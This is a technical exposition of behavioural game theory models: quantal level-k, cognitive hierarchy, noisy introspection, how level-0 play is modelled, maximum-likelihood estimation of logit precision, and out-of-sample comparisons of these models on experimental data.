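Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*, collected 400 choices in ten games. According to Wright and Leyton-Brown, their model combines level-k reasoning with quantal responses, and one version adds a type of player who chooses the equilibrium strategy. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, extended the theory to five boundedly rational types, who differ in how they model other players and in how well they identify the best choice given their beliefs. They tested it in symmetric games with three actions per player. They also tested for a type with rational expectations about the other players and rejected it. Rogers and colleagues credit the 1995 paper, rather than the 1994 one, with first combining noisy responses with beliefs that include only lower-level players.

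The version that Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, or QLk, has three levels and leaves out the equilibrium type, because many games have several equilibria and the model would need a rule for choosing one. It works as follows:

- Level-0 players choose every action with equal probability.
- Level-1 players make a logit response to level-0 play, with precision λ1.
- Level-2 players believe that the others make a logit response to level-0 play with precision λ1(2).
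- Level-2 players make a logit response to that belief, with precision λ2.

The other two parameters are the shares of level-1 and level-2 players, α1 and α2. The remaining players, a share of 1 − α1 − α2, are level 0. The predicted play in a population is the average of the three levels' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares.

The belief precision λ1(2) is the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, and it can differ from λ1, the precision of level-1 players' actual choices. Stahl and Haruvy (2008), in *Level-n bounded rationality and dominated strategies in normal-form games*, give some reason to allow for a difference. They note that people generally avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do, but seldom believe that others will avoid them. Stahl and Wilson interpret λ1(2) more broadly, as a belief about level-0 and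 level-1 players together, and the level-0 players lower its value.

In the running game, let all three precisions equal 0.5. Level-1 row players expect their opponent to choose at random, so they choose U with probability 0.88, as in the previous section's example. Level-1 column players split evenly.

Level-2 column players expect row players to choose U with probability 0.88. For them L is worth 0.12 and R 0.88, a difference of 0.76. They choose L with probability 1/[1 + exp(0.5 × 0.76)], or 0.41, whereas noiseless level-2 column players would never choose it. Level-2 row players, like level-1 row players, expect column players to split evenly, so they also choose U with probability 0.88.

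With level shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the population probabilities are

U: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.77

L: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.47

Changing one parameter at a time makes clear what each of them does.

| Change | Share of U | Share of L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 47% |
| λ1 raised to 2 | 81% | 47% |
| λ2 raised to 2 | 80% | 40% |
| λ1(2) raised to 2 | 77% | 46% |
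| λ1(2) lowered to 0 | 77% | 50% |
| Level-0 share cut to 0.1, level-1 share raised to 0.6 | 84% | 47% |

Raising λ1 makes level-1 row players choose U almost always. It does not change level-2 play, because level-2 players' beliefs depend on λ1(2), the precision they attribute to level-1 players. Raising λ2 changes level-2 play in both roles, but more for column players because their original response was weak. Changing λ1(2) does not affect row players, because level-1 column players are indifferent between L and R and would split evenly at any precision.

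A simpler way to add mistakes to level-k is to give each level above 0 a fixed error rate. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this model Lk. Its players don't expect others to make errors. With an error rate of 12%, level-1 row players choose U 88% of the time, as in QLk, but level-2 column players choose L only 12% of the time, compared with 41% in QLk. Most of this gap comes from the low stakes for column players, who can lose at most 1 by choosing wrongly. Even if they were certain that the row player would choose U, they would still choose L 38% of the time at a precision of 0.5.

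### Quantal cognitive hierarchy

The number of parameters in QLk grows quickly as levels are added. Adding level-3 players raises it from five to nine, because the model then also needs their share of the population, their precision, their belief about level-2 players' precision, and their belief about the precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players.

In quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH), players hold the beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model, so each level responds quantally to the mixture of all lower levels. In the simplest versions, players at every level above 0 have the same precision and know the precision of the levels below them.

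With the same level shares and a precision of 0.5, level-2 column players in the running game believe there are three level-0 row players for every four at level 1. They expect U with probability (0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.88)/0.7, or 0.72, so they choose L with probability 0.45, up from 0.41 in QLk. No other players' choices change, and the share of all column players choosing L rises from 47% to 48%. QLk would give the same result with a belief precision of about 0.23, so two accounts of what level-2 players believe can be impossible to tell apart in a single game.

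Poisson-QCH also assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, which leaves only two parameters, τ and λ. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, it predicts 74% for U and 49% for L. But τ sets both the share of level-0 players and the average depth of reasoning, so the model doesn't fit a population with many level-0 players and also many who reason several steps. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) therefore uses a "Spike-Poisson" distribution with a third parameter, ε. A fraction ε of the players are level 0, and the rest follow the Poisson distribution.

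### Noisy introspection

The models so far divide people into levels. In *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt instead assume that everyone reasons in the same way, but that each further step is noisier. A player's choice is a logit response to what they think the other player will do. That belief is a noisier response to what they think the other player expects of them, and so on. In the version Goeree and Holt estimated, the precision at depth k is λ0/t^k, where λ0 is the precision of the actual choice and t is greater than 1.

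With λ0 = 0.5 and t = 2, the precisions are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. To find the prediction, we start far down the chain, where precision is almost zero and play is almost uniform, and work back up. In the running game, the predicted probabilities are 0.87 for U and 0.44 for L. If t is very large, players treat their opponents as random, which is level-1 behaviour, and the probabilities become 0.88 for U and 0.50 for L.

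Noisy introspection always gives a unique prediction, because the noise eventually removes the effect of where the chain of reasoning starts. The effort game of the previous section has three symmetric logit equilibria at λ = 10, but noisy introspection with λ0 = 10 and t = 2 predicts that players choose high effort 96% of the time.

Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) reintroduce levels in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*. Their level-k player reasons with constant precision for k steps and then assumes uniform play. This is QLk with any number of levels, one common precision and correct beliefs about that precision. With infinite precision it becomes ordinary level-k. As k increases at a finite precision, choices approach a QRE if they converge. In the running game they converge when λ = 0.5, and by level 7 the probabilities are 0.83 for U and 0.42 for L, the same as in QRE to two decimal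 places. They don't converge when λ = 2, and the probability of U keeps swinging between about 0.6 and 1.

Goeree and colleagues wanted to know whether people expect others' choices to be noisy. They started from a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed in 2012 to reveal levels of reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Since asking for 20 is the obvious choice for somebody who ignores the other player, Arad and Rubinstein took it as level 0. Level 1 is then 19, level 2 is 18, and so on.

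Goeree and colleagues put the numbers in a row of ten boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the other player's. With the numbers in increasing order, this is the original game, and 77% of choices corresponded to levels 1 to 3. In an "extreme" version, the boxes run from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the right-hand end. A level-1 player should now take the 11, next to the 20, and get 31 in total. However, a substantial fraction of subjects took the 19, which is the level-9 choice.

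Choosing 19 makes sense if other people's choices are spread out, because it gives up only 1 compared with taking 20 and has some chance of winning the bonus. A level-k player who makes mistakes but expects none from others has no such reason to choose 19. Goeree and colleagues also asked subjects how many of the other 23 people in their session would choose each box. In the games with numbers from 11 to 20, none of the 216 answers put everyone in a single box, and 87% spread them over three to seven boxes. These answers are fairly direct evidence that people expect varied play, though a subject who expects others to choose differently from one another, each without error, would answer similarly.

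### The quantal hierarchy model

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, start from limits on players' ability to process information. Their quantal hierarchy model has two parameters. The parameter β (beta) is the precision of the player's own choice, and γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how fast precision falls with each step of reasoning. At depth k the precision is β × γ^k. Precision follows the same pattern in noisy introspection, with 1/t in place of γ.

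A player begins with default probabilities for the actions and pays a cost for departing from them, as in the control-cost derivation of the logit rule. If the defaults are equal, a single choice follows the ordinary logit rule. When there are further steps to consider, the player adds to each action's immediate payoff a value for what may follow. The probability of an action at depth k is then proportional to

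default probability × exp[β × γ^k × (immediate payoff + value of later steps)]

Solving the deeper choices first, with their lower precision, gives the value of later steps. Reasoning stops when precision is so close to zero that the player can no longer tell payoffs apart.

Evans and Prokopenko illustrate this with a player who asks for a percentage of a pie from a "fairness calculator". The calculator gets 100 − a from accepting a request for a% and 50 from rejecting it, in which case the player gets nothing. With unlimited precision and γ = 1, the player foresees that the calculator will reject anything above 50 and asks for 49. With γ = 0, the player treats acceptance of any request as a coin toss and asks for 100. In between, the player expects the calculator to respond with precision βγ. If βγ is 0.1, the player expects a request for 49 to have only a 52% chance of acceptance, and the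 best request is 39, with a 75% chance.

This example has two moves in sequence, and the model applies directly to such games. For simultaneous games, Evans and Prokopenko treat each step of reasoning as a move. Of the five models they tested on held-out data from four kinds of game, this one had the best average rank, although QRE did better in the number-guessing game.

The model reduces to a form of QRE when γ = 1 and default probabilities are equal, because players then attribute their own precision to everyone else at every step. When γ is below 1, they underestimate the precision of others.

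### How far beliefs differ from actual play

Of these models, only QRE requires beliefs to be correct. We can measure the error in the others using the running game. The table compares how often column players expect row players to choose U with how often row players actually choose it. For the models with levels, it uses level shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the beliefs of level-2 players. The precision of actual choices is 0.5 in every model except noiseless level-k.

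| Model | Expected share of U | Actual share of U |
|---|---|---|
| QRE | 83% | 83% |
| Noiseless level-k | 100% | 85% |
| QLk | 88% | 77% |
| QCH | 72% | 77% |
| Noisy introspection, t = 2 | 73% | 87% |

Level-2 players in QLk overestimate how often others choose U because they ignore level-0 players. In QCH, they account for level-0 players but ignore others at their own level, who choose U more often than average. In noisy introspection, players think that others respond less sharply than they really do. Level-1 players, whom the table leaves out, expect others to choose U 50% of the time in every model that includes them.

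Heterogeneity alone doesn't separate these models from QRE. Rogers and colleagues define a version of QRE in which players have different precisions but know how precision varies across the population. They also define a truncated version, in which players don't imagine that others have precision above a certain level, and show that the cognitive hierarchy model is a limiting case of this truncated version.

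### What level-0 players do

Every belief in a level-based model ultimately depends on level 0, so a small change there can alter the choices of players at all higher levels. Suppose that level-0 row players choose U 51% of the time instead of 50%. Without noise, level-1 column players are no longer indifferent, and all of them choose R. Level-2 row players expect this and switch from U to D. With the usual shares, U falls from 85% to 55% of row choices and L falls from 35% to 15% of column choices.

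Quantal responses make the model much less fragile. In QLk with all precisions at 0.5, the same change lowers the probability that a level-1 column player chooses L only from 0.50 to 0.4975. A larger change still matters: if level-0 row players choose U 75% of the time, perhaps because the payoff of 9 attracts them, the population shares move from 77% and 47% to 83% and 45%.

Uniform play is the usual assumption for level-0 players because it needs no knowledge of the particular game. Camerer and colleagues called it a placeholder. Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that it is often implausible, for example when one action pays every player very little whatever the others do. Some modellers choose a level-0 rule to suit the setting. For hide-and-seek games, Crawford and Iriberri adapted level-k to account for hiding places that stand out because of their labels or positions.

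Goeree and colleagues object that without a general way to derive level-0 play from the game, this practice has the flavour of "doing theory with a dummy variable". Their own experiment shows how much a player's inferred level can depend on the assumed level-0 play. If level-0 players pick boxes at random, every box except the rightmost has a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus of 20, which adds 2 to its expected value. The box with 19 is then worth 21 and is the best choice wherever it stands. A person who picks it in the extreme version is at level 9 if level-0 players always pick 20, but at level 1 if they pick at random.

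Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a general rule that would work in any game. They considered features of an action that a player could notice without thinking about what others want:

- the highest payoff it could bring
- the lowest payoff it could bring
- whether it could lead to the highest total payoff for everyone
- how unfair its outcomes could be
- what it would pay if the other player did the same

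Some of these features could attract people in the traveller's dilemma, where claims range from 180 to 300 cents. If both travellers make the same claim, 300 pays the most. This may help explain why most people claimed 300 when the penalty was 5 cents, although no noiseless player above level 0 would claim 300. But this feature doesn't depend on the penalty, so it can't explain why most people claimed 180 when the penalty was 180 cents.

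The lowest possible payoff does depend on the penalty. A claim of 180 guarantees 180 cents. Any higher claim guarantees 175 cents when the penalty is 5, and nothing when it is 180. A rule that selects only the safest action would pick 180 in both cases, but a rule that scores actions by their worst payoff would favour 180 slightly when the penalty is 5 and strongly when it is 180. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested both kinds of rule for each feature.

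The model they recommend gives each action a weighted sum of such scores, with four weights to estimate. They selected it for how well it worked with Spike-Poisson QCH, but it also improved the predictions of the other iterative models they tried. Its level-0 players can respond to payoffs in fairly sophisticated ways, but they are still level 0 because they form no belief about how other players will pursue their own interests.

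## What fitting the precision to data does

The models described so far don't fix the precision, λ, or several other parameters. Researchers choose the values that make people's observed choices most likely under the model. For the logit rule, we can derive exactly which feature of the data determines the fitted λ, which shows why very different kinds of behaviour can give the same value.

### Maximum likelihood in one case

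Suppose 100 people play the running game as row players, each against a computer that chooses L or R with equal probability, and 80 of them choose U. Against this opponent, the expected payoff is 4.5 from U and 0.5 from D, so a logit player chooses U with probability P = 1/[1 + exp(−4λ)].

If the choices are independent, the likelihood of the data is P^80 × (1 − P)^20. This number is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, 80 ln P + 20 ln(1 − P), which peaks at the same λ.

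| λ | Probability of U | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −69.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | −53.1 |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | −50.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −52.7 |
| 1 | 0.98 | −81.8 |

The value of λ at the peak is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Here the peak is where P equals the observed share of 0.8, which requires exp(4λ) = 4, so λ = ln(4)/4, or about 0.35. The data are about 14 times as likely at this value as at λ = 0.5.

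The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the less chance is likely to have moved the estimate. Woerman's lecture slides on logit estimation, *Week 7*, give the standard formula, in which the standard error is one over the square root of the curvature. The curvature here is 256, so the standard error is 1/16, and a 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.22 to 0.47. If only ten people had played and eight had chosen U, the estimate would still be 0.35, but its standard error would be 0.20.

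### The fit matches average payoffs

The same calculation works for any number of actions, as long as players' beliefs do not depend on λ. Write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a. The log of the logit probability of a player's chosen action is

λ × u(chosen action) − ln Σ exp(λ × u(a))

where the sum runs over all the actions. As λ increases, the first term grows at the rate u(chosen action). The second term grows at the rate Σ P(a) × u(a), which is the average payoff of a player who follows the model. Adding up over N choices, the slope of the log-likelihood is

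N × (average payoff of the observed choices − average payoff in the model)

The slope is zero at the peak, so the best-fitting λ makes the two averages equal. In the example, the observed choices have an average payoff of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.7, and λ = 0.35 is the precision at which logit players average 3.7. *Payoff* here means the expected payoff of the chosen action, so the fit doesn't depend on whether the people who chose U were lucky with the coin.

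No other precision gives the same average, because the average payoff always rises with λ unless all the payoffs are equal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for the same exponential formula. The matching result is standard. Bierlaire derives it in *Maximum likelihood estimation* for logit models in which a choice can depend on several attributes, such as price and travel time. The average of each attribute over the chosen options has to be the same in the data and in the model. In the game, the only attribute is the expected payoff, and λ is its weight.

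With two actions, the average payoff determines the share choosing each one, but with three, different shares can produce the same average. Suppose the actions are worth 4, 2 and 0. In one group, 60% choose the best action, 30% the middle one and 10% the worst. In another, 75% choose the best and 25% the worst. Both groups average 3, so the fitted λ is 0.42 for both.

Their log-likelihoods are also identical at every λ, because the formula depends on the data only through the average payoff. The fitted model predicts shares of about 62%, 27% and 12%, which are close to the first group's shares but far from the second's. Because the estimate and the height of the peak are the same for both groups, a researcher has to compare the predicted and observed shares of each action to see the poor fit.

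### Three populations with the same precision

If all 100 row players had chosen U, they would have averaged 4.5 instead of 3.7. The estimate of 0.35 reflects the size of this loss of 0.8, but not its cause. At least three quite different populations would choose U 80% of the time:

- **Logit players:** everybody has a precision of 0.35 and picks D with probability 20%.
- **Maximisers and random choosers:** 60% of people always take the better action, and the other 40% toss a coin.
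- **Maximisers with different beliefs:** everybody takes the action they think is better, but 20% are convinced that the computer will choose R, which makes D the better action for them.

Maximum likelihood gives λ = 0.35 for every population, but only the first contains anyone with that precision. More choices from the same game would only narrow the interval around 0.35.

Changing the payoffs is more informative. If the prize in UL falls from 9 to 3, U is worth only 1 more than D against the coin toss. Logit players then choose U 59% of the time. A mix of maximisers and random choosers still chooses U 80% of the time, and so does a group of maximisers with different beliefs, since D is still better for anyone who expects R. To tell these last two groups apart, we can restore the prize of 9 and raise the row player's payoff in UR from 0 to 2. U is then better than D whatever the computer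 does, so every maximiser chooses it, and only random choosers sometimes choose D.

| Population | Original game | Prize cut to 3 | UR raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit players, λ = 0.35 | 80% | 59% | 85% |
| 60% maximisers, 40% random choosers | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Maximisers, 20% of whom expect R | 80% | 80% | 100% |

The extra games help only if the researcher looks at them separately. Suppose the population of maximisers and random choosers plays the original game and the one with a prize of 3, and the researcher fits a single λ to both. The fit then only has to match the average payoff across the two games. The estimate is 0.43, which predicts that 85% choose U in the first game and 61% in the second, when the true figure is 80% in both. The 5-point overestimate offsets the 19-point underestimate in the average payoff because the stakes are higher in the first game.

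### Precision when players' levels are hidden

In a quantal level-k model, the researcher sees people's choices but not their levels, and any choice could have come from any level. *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data* (2020) extends the matching result to cases like this. Each choice is weighted by the probability that the person who made it is a level-1 player, and the fitted λ1 makes the model's average payoff for level 1 equal the weighted average payoff of the observed choices. The same holds for λ2, with payoffs calculated from level-2 players' beliefs.

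Suppose again that 80 of 100 row players choose U, and assume that 30 are level 0 and 70 are level 1. The level-0 players make 15 of the U choices, so the level-1 players must make the other 65, which is 93% of their choices. This requires λ1 = 0.64.

We can check this against the matching condition. A person who chose U has a 65/80 probability of being a level-1 player, and a person who chose D has a 5/20 probability. The 80 choices of U therefore count as 65 level-1 choices and the 20 choices of D as 5, and the average payoff of these 70 choices is 4.21. A logit player with λ1 = 0.64 has the same expected payoff.

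The assumed share of level-0 players makes a large difference to λ1:

| Share of level-0 players | Best-fitting λ1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.64 |
| 40% | infinite |

Every row fits the data equally well. The last is the population of maximisers and random choosers again.

Wright and Leyton-Brown had a similar problem with Lk, the model in which higher levels make mistakes at a fixed rate. A random mistake looks just like a level-0 choice, so the 95% interval for the share of level-0 players ran from 1% to 42%, even with data from 142 games. With QLk, the interval on the same data was 29% to 35%. Unlike Lk's mistakes, QLk's logit mistakes depend on the stakes, so a large set of games contains enough variation to separate them from level-0 choices.

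As a check, they simulated choices in the same games from a QLk population with known parameters, then estimated those parameters from the simulated choices. For each of the five parameters, the 95% interval contained the true value in at least 93 of 100 attempts. The data are therefore rich enough to recover the precisions of people who follow QLk, but the check does not test whether real people follow it.

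The assumed beliefs matter as much as the assumed shares, because the payoffs in the matching condition depend on those beliefs. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) fits several models to the same set of choices, and the highest estimate of precision was almost five times the lowest. The estimate was 0.075 when everybody was assumed to be level 3, 0.252 with a mixture of levels 1 and 2, and 0.359 in a hybrid of level-k and equilibrium, which fit best.

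The precision that level-2 players attribute to level-1 players, λ1(2), has no matching condition, because changing it alters level-2 players' beliefs and therefore their expected payoffs. The condition also fails for the common λ in quantal cognitive hierarchy, because that λ affects players' beliefs too.

### Two ways to fit quantal response equilibrium

In quantal response equilibrium, a higher λ makes row players respond more sharply to payoff differences, but it also changes what column players do, and therefore the expected payoffs of U and D. This adds a term to the slope of the log-likelihood, so at the λ that maximizes the likelihood, the average payoff in the model generally differs from the average payoff in the data.

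Bland and Turocy compare two ways to deal with this. The equilibrium-curve method computes the QRE for each λ and selects the λ that makes the data most likely. It starts at λ = 0, where the QRE is known to be uniform play. It then takes a short step in the curve's current direction, corrects the result until the equilibrium equations hold again, and repeats. *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the free game-theory package Gambit, uses this method to reproduce one of McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 estimates.

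The empirical-payoff method fits λ without solving for equilibrium. It treats the observed frequencies of play as the players' beliefs, calculates each action's expected payoff against them, and holds those payoffs fixed while fitting λ. Gambit's documentation describes this as replacing the game with a collection of independent decision problems. Predicted average payoffs again match the observed ones, although if all players share one λ, only the total over the players has to match.

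If the observed frequencies are exactly a QRE, both methods recover the same λ. But real data never lie exactly on the curve, because samples are finite and the model may be wrong. In a game from a 2008 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, the equilibrium-curve method gives λ = 1.23 and the empirical-payoff method gives 1.07.

The gap can be much wider. Jack Ochs had people play the running game for 52 periods with a prize of 4 instead of 9. In Nash equilibrium, row players choose U 50% of the time and column players choose L 20% of the time. McKelvey and Palfrey divided the periods into four blocks, and Bland and Turocy fitted each block both ways, using McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs.

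| Periods | Observed U, L | Equilibrium curve: U, L | λ | Empirical payoffs: U, L | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53%, 37% | 62%, 38% | 1.86 | 56%, 49% | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57%, 39% | 61%, 41% | 1.57 | 60%, 44% | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61%, 30% | 61%, 30% | 3.31 | 62%, 38% | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 46%, 29% | 50%, 20% | infinite | 50%, 50% | 0 |

In the first block, the observed frequencies give the two players a combined expected payoff of 0.86 in the rescaled units. The empirical-payoff fit reproduces this total, while the fitted QRE gives 0.92.

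In the last block, the same choices look perfectly precise or completely random depending on the method. Column players chose L 29% of the time. U was the better action for row players because that share was above 20%, yet they chose U less than half the time, which made L the better action for column players. Both groups therefore favoured the action that was worse against the other's actual play, so a logit rule with fixed payoffs fits best at λ = 0. But the frequencies are also fairly close to Nash equilibrium, which the QRE curve approaches as λ goes to infinity.

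Bland and Turocy also simulated data with a known precision, using an auction in which two bidders each know only their own value for an object, and the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. The true λ was 16. The median equilibrium-curve estimate was 16.1 when the bidders' values came from a low range and 16.2 when they came from a slightly higher one, while the medians for the empirical-payoff method were 12.9 and 15.0. A researcher using the empirical-payoff method might conclude that people bid less precisely when values are low, although the simulated bidders were equally precise in both cases. In some other games, the method tends to overestimate λ.

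In *Application*, a chapter of his online textbook, Bland says he used the empirical-payoff method in an earlier paper but now solves for the equilibrium instead. Bland and Turocy argue that in two-player games, researchers rarely if ever have good reason to use the method just because equilibria can be slow to compute, which is why it was adopted. They traced the curve for an auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. The empirical-payoff estimate describes how closely people responded to the payoffs they actually faced, but it drops the equilibrium assumption that distinguishes QRE from other models of noisy choice.

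The equilibrium-curve method can fail in games with several equilibria, because the curve can have separate branches and a search can get stuck on the wrong one. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, ran four searches on one invented data set for such a game. Three converged to a λ of about 0.43. The fourth got stuck on another branch at 3.17, where the fit was far worse. Running several searches from different starting points reveals such failures.

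### When one game cannot determine the precision

Sometimes the data contain no information about λ. In the running game, column players who face a coin-tossing row player split evenly at any precision, so the likelihood is flat however many observations we collect. For the same reason, row players' choices in this game contain no information about λ1(2). Maximum likelihood software will usually still report a number. Wright and Leyton-Brown warn that the estimate of a parameter with no effect on the fit is arbitrary, and that it would be wrong to draw economic conclusions from it.

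Another failure occurs when uniform play is itself a Nash equilibrium. If the prize in the running game is 1 instead of 9, neither player can gain by deviating when both randomise evenly. Uniform play is then the only QRE at every λ, so an even split could come from people who ignore payoffs or from people who respond to them perfectly. Bland and Turocy point out that pure coordination games, in which players only want to match each other, raise the same problem when the best-fitting play is uniform.

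With the prize of 9, QRE's predictions do depend on λ, but row players' choices alone may fit two values. QRE predicts that they choose U 70% of the time both at λ of about 0.22 and at λ = 5. Column players' choices can distinguish the two values, since QRE predicts that they choose L 48% of the time at the lower value and 12% at the higher one.

Very accurate choices cause a different problem. If all 100 row players choose U against the coin toss, their average payoff is 4.5, which the logit rule approaches as λ rises but never reaches. The likelihood therefore keeps rising with λ, so the estimate is infinite. The data still provide a lower bound, because if λ were below about 0.87, the chance of all 100 players choosing U would be less than 5%.

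If one of the 100 switches to D, the estimate drops from infinity to 1.15, and a second switch lowers it to 0.97. At high precision the predicted choices hardly change with λ, so a few people can change the estimate a lot. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) describes the same effect in learning experiments where people choose repeatedly between options worth between 0 and 1. Most of the visible change in behaviour happens as the precision rises from 0 to 10, and larger values are hard to tell apart.

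## How well the fitted models predict new games

Researchers can test a fitted precision by using it to predict choices in games outside the estimation data. This is a harder test than matching the original data, which a model can do even if it misdescribes how players choose. In the previous section's example, where 80 of 100 row players chose U, a logit rule with λ = 0.35 fits exactly as well as a mix of 60% maximisers and 40% random choosers. Each makes the observed choices about 10^8.4 times as likely as random play would.

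If the people are such a mix, 80 of another 100 will still choose U when the prize is cut from 9 to 3, while the logit rule predicts only 59. Without refitting, the mixture model again makes the choices 10^8.4 times as likely as random play does, but the logit rule's figure falls to 10^3.9.

### Holding out whole games

Few researchers had run this kind of test before Wright and Leyton-Brown began their comparison. They went through 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the main models and found 24 relevant studies. Only three compared how well two or more of the models predicted new data, and none of those three included QLk.

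For their own comparison, Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten studies published between 1994 and 2009, with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. Each player had three actions in 108 of the games. In several studies, a point was a 1% chance of winning $2, worth 2 cents on average, while in others it was worth a fixed number of cents. Because λ depends on the payoff unit, they converted all payoffs to expected cents.

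They then used the standard method of cross-validation. They divided the games at random into ten parts, spreading each study's games evenly among them. They fitted each model to nine parts by maximum likelihood, used it to predict the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part once. They did all this ten times with different random divisions, so they fitted each model 100 times.

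All the choices from a game were kept together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a flexible model could have learned how people play a test game from other choices in the same game. Most people played several games, so the same person could still appear in both sets. The comparison therefore tests predictions for new games played by groups of people already represented in the training data.

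The score is the number of powers of ten by which a model makes the held-out choices more likely than random play does, averaged over the ten parts. The best models scored a little over 110. Each part contains about 1,400 choices, so a score of 110 means that the model gave a typical choice about 20% more probability than random play would. In a game with three actions, that is 40% instead of 33%.

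### Noisy choice and limited reasoning both help

On the pooled data, QLk predicted better than QRE and noisy introspection, which include noisy responses but don't distinguish between players. It also predicted better than level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy, in which players reason for different numbers of steps but their mistakes don't depend on how much payoff they lose. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy predicted the pooled data better than QRE and noisy introspection did, but neither pair was consistently better across the individual studies.

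Logit responses and levels above 1 both improve the predictions of Poisson-QCH, which scored 110.5. Poisson cognitive hierarchy, the same model without logit responses at its higher levels, scored about 90. A model with logit responses but only levels 0 and 1, in which nobody considers the other player's payoffs, scored 87.4. Removing either feature from Poisson-QCH therefore lowers the score by 20 or more, which is equivalent to reducing the probability of a typical choice by about 4%.

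QLk did not win everywhere. Some other model predicted significantly better in four of the ten studies:

- Stahl and Wilson's 1995 study
- a 1998 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta
- Goeree and Holt's 2001 study
- a 2003 study by David Cooper and John Van Huyck

Wright and Leyton-Brown found essentially no relationship between how well a model performed on a study's data and whether that study had examined the model. This reduces the concern that Stahl and Wilson's data would favour the model they had invented.

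Which model predicted best also depended on the type of game. QRE predicted best in 23 games that players can solve in two rounds of eliminating dominated actions. QLk had no significant lead in the 21 games whose only equilibrium requires randomising, a group that would include the running game.

Nash equilibrium with a uniform error rate did worse than all five models in eight of the ten studies. One exception was Stahl and Wilson's 1995 study, perhaps because its subjects were fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students. Well over half of the play predicted by the fitted equilibrium model was uniform noise.

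### Fewer parameters, slightly better predictions

Some of QLk's estimates looked odd, especially the very low precision that level-2 players seemed to attribute to level-1 players. This led Wright and Leyton-Brown to try simpler and more complicated versions, 29 in all. They varied the highest level, whether all levels share one precision, whether players know the precision of the levels below them, and whether players hold level-k or cognitive-hierarchy beliefs.

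| Model | Parameters | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 | ±1.0 |
| Level-k beliefs, Poisson levels, one precision | 2 | 106.9 | ±0.3 |
| Poisson-QCH | 2 | 110.5 | ±0.3 |
| QCH up to level 3, one precision | 4 | 110.4 | ±0.5 |
| QLk, original version | 5 | 108.7 | ±0.6 |
| QCH up to level 5, one precision | 6 | 111.2 | ±0.4 |
| QLk up to level 3, one precision, free beliefs about precision | 7 | 113.5 | ±1.5 |
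| QCH up to level 3, separate precisions, free beliefs about precision | 10 | 113.0 | ±0.9 |

Poisson-QCH has three fewer parameters than the original QLk and predicted better. It made a held-out part of the data over 60 times as likely (a difference of 1.8 powers of ten), but the improvement is only about 0.3% per choice. Its simplicity is therefore a stronger reason to prefer it than its accuracy.

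The four models with the highest scores all let players be wrong about other players' precision. Their scores also varied more from one random division of the games to another. Wright and Leyton-Brown took this as a possible sign of overfitting, which occurs when a model fits chance features of its training data. The intervals in the table reflect only this variation between divisions of the same 142 games, not the uncertainty about which games a future experimenter might choose.

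The search also showed that a good fit to the training games can be misleading. A model had the same rank on the training games as on the held-out games only 45% of the time, and the average difference was 1.5 places. One version of QLk with four levels above level 0 ranked fifth on the training games and fourteenth on the held-out ones.

This is a reason for caution about improvements that researchers have tested only by how well they fit existing data. In *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023) replaced the Poisson distribution of levels with one estimated from each person's choices. They tested it on a game in which people pick whole numbers and the lowest number picked by only one person wins. Their version cut the distance between modelled and observed play by nearly half compared with Poisson-QCH. But that result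 comes from repeated play of a single game, so it does not show whether the estimated levels would help predict play in a different one.

For games that people play once, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend Poisson-QCH, with a precision of λ = 0.20 and an average level of τ = 1.12 as starting values. These are the medians of their estimates from the pooled data. With payoffs in cents, a precision of 0.20 means that a player picks the better of two actions 73% of the time when it is worth 5 cents more, and 88% of the time when it is worth 10 cents more. With an average level of 1.12, 33% of players are level 0.

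### Better rules for level 0

In a game with two actions, these level-0 players alone give each action at least 16% of the choices, so the model cannot predict a share above 84% for either action. That rules out both results in Goeree and Holt's version of the running game, where the top row's share was 96% with the $3.20 payoff and 8% with the 44-cent payoff. But a level-0 player who picks the row with the largest possible payoff would choose the top row when it can pay $3.20 and the bottom row, which can pay 80 cents, when the top row can pay only 44 cents.

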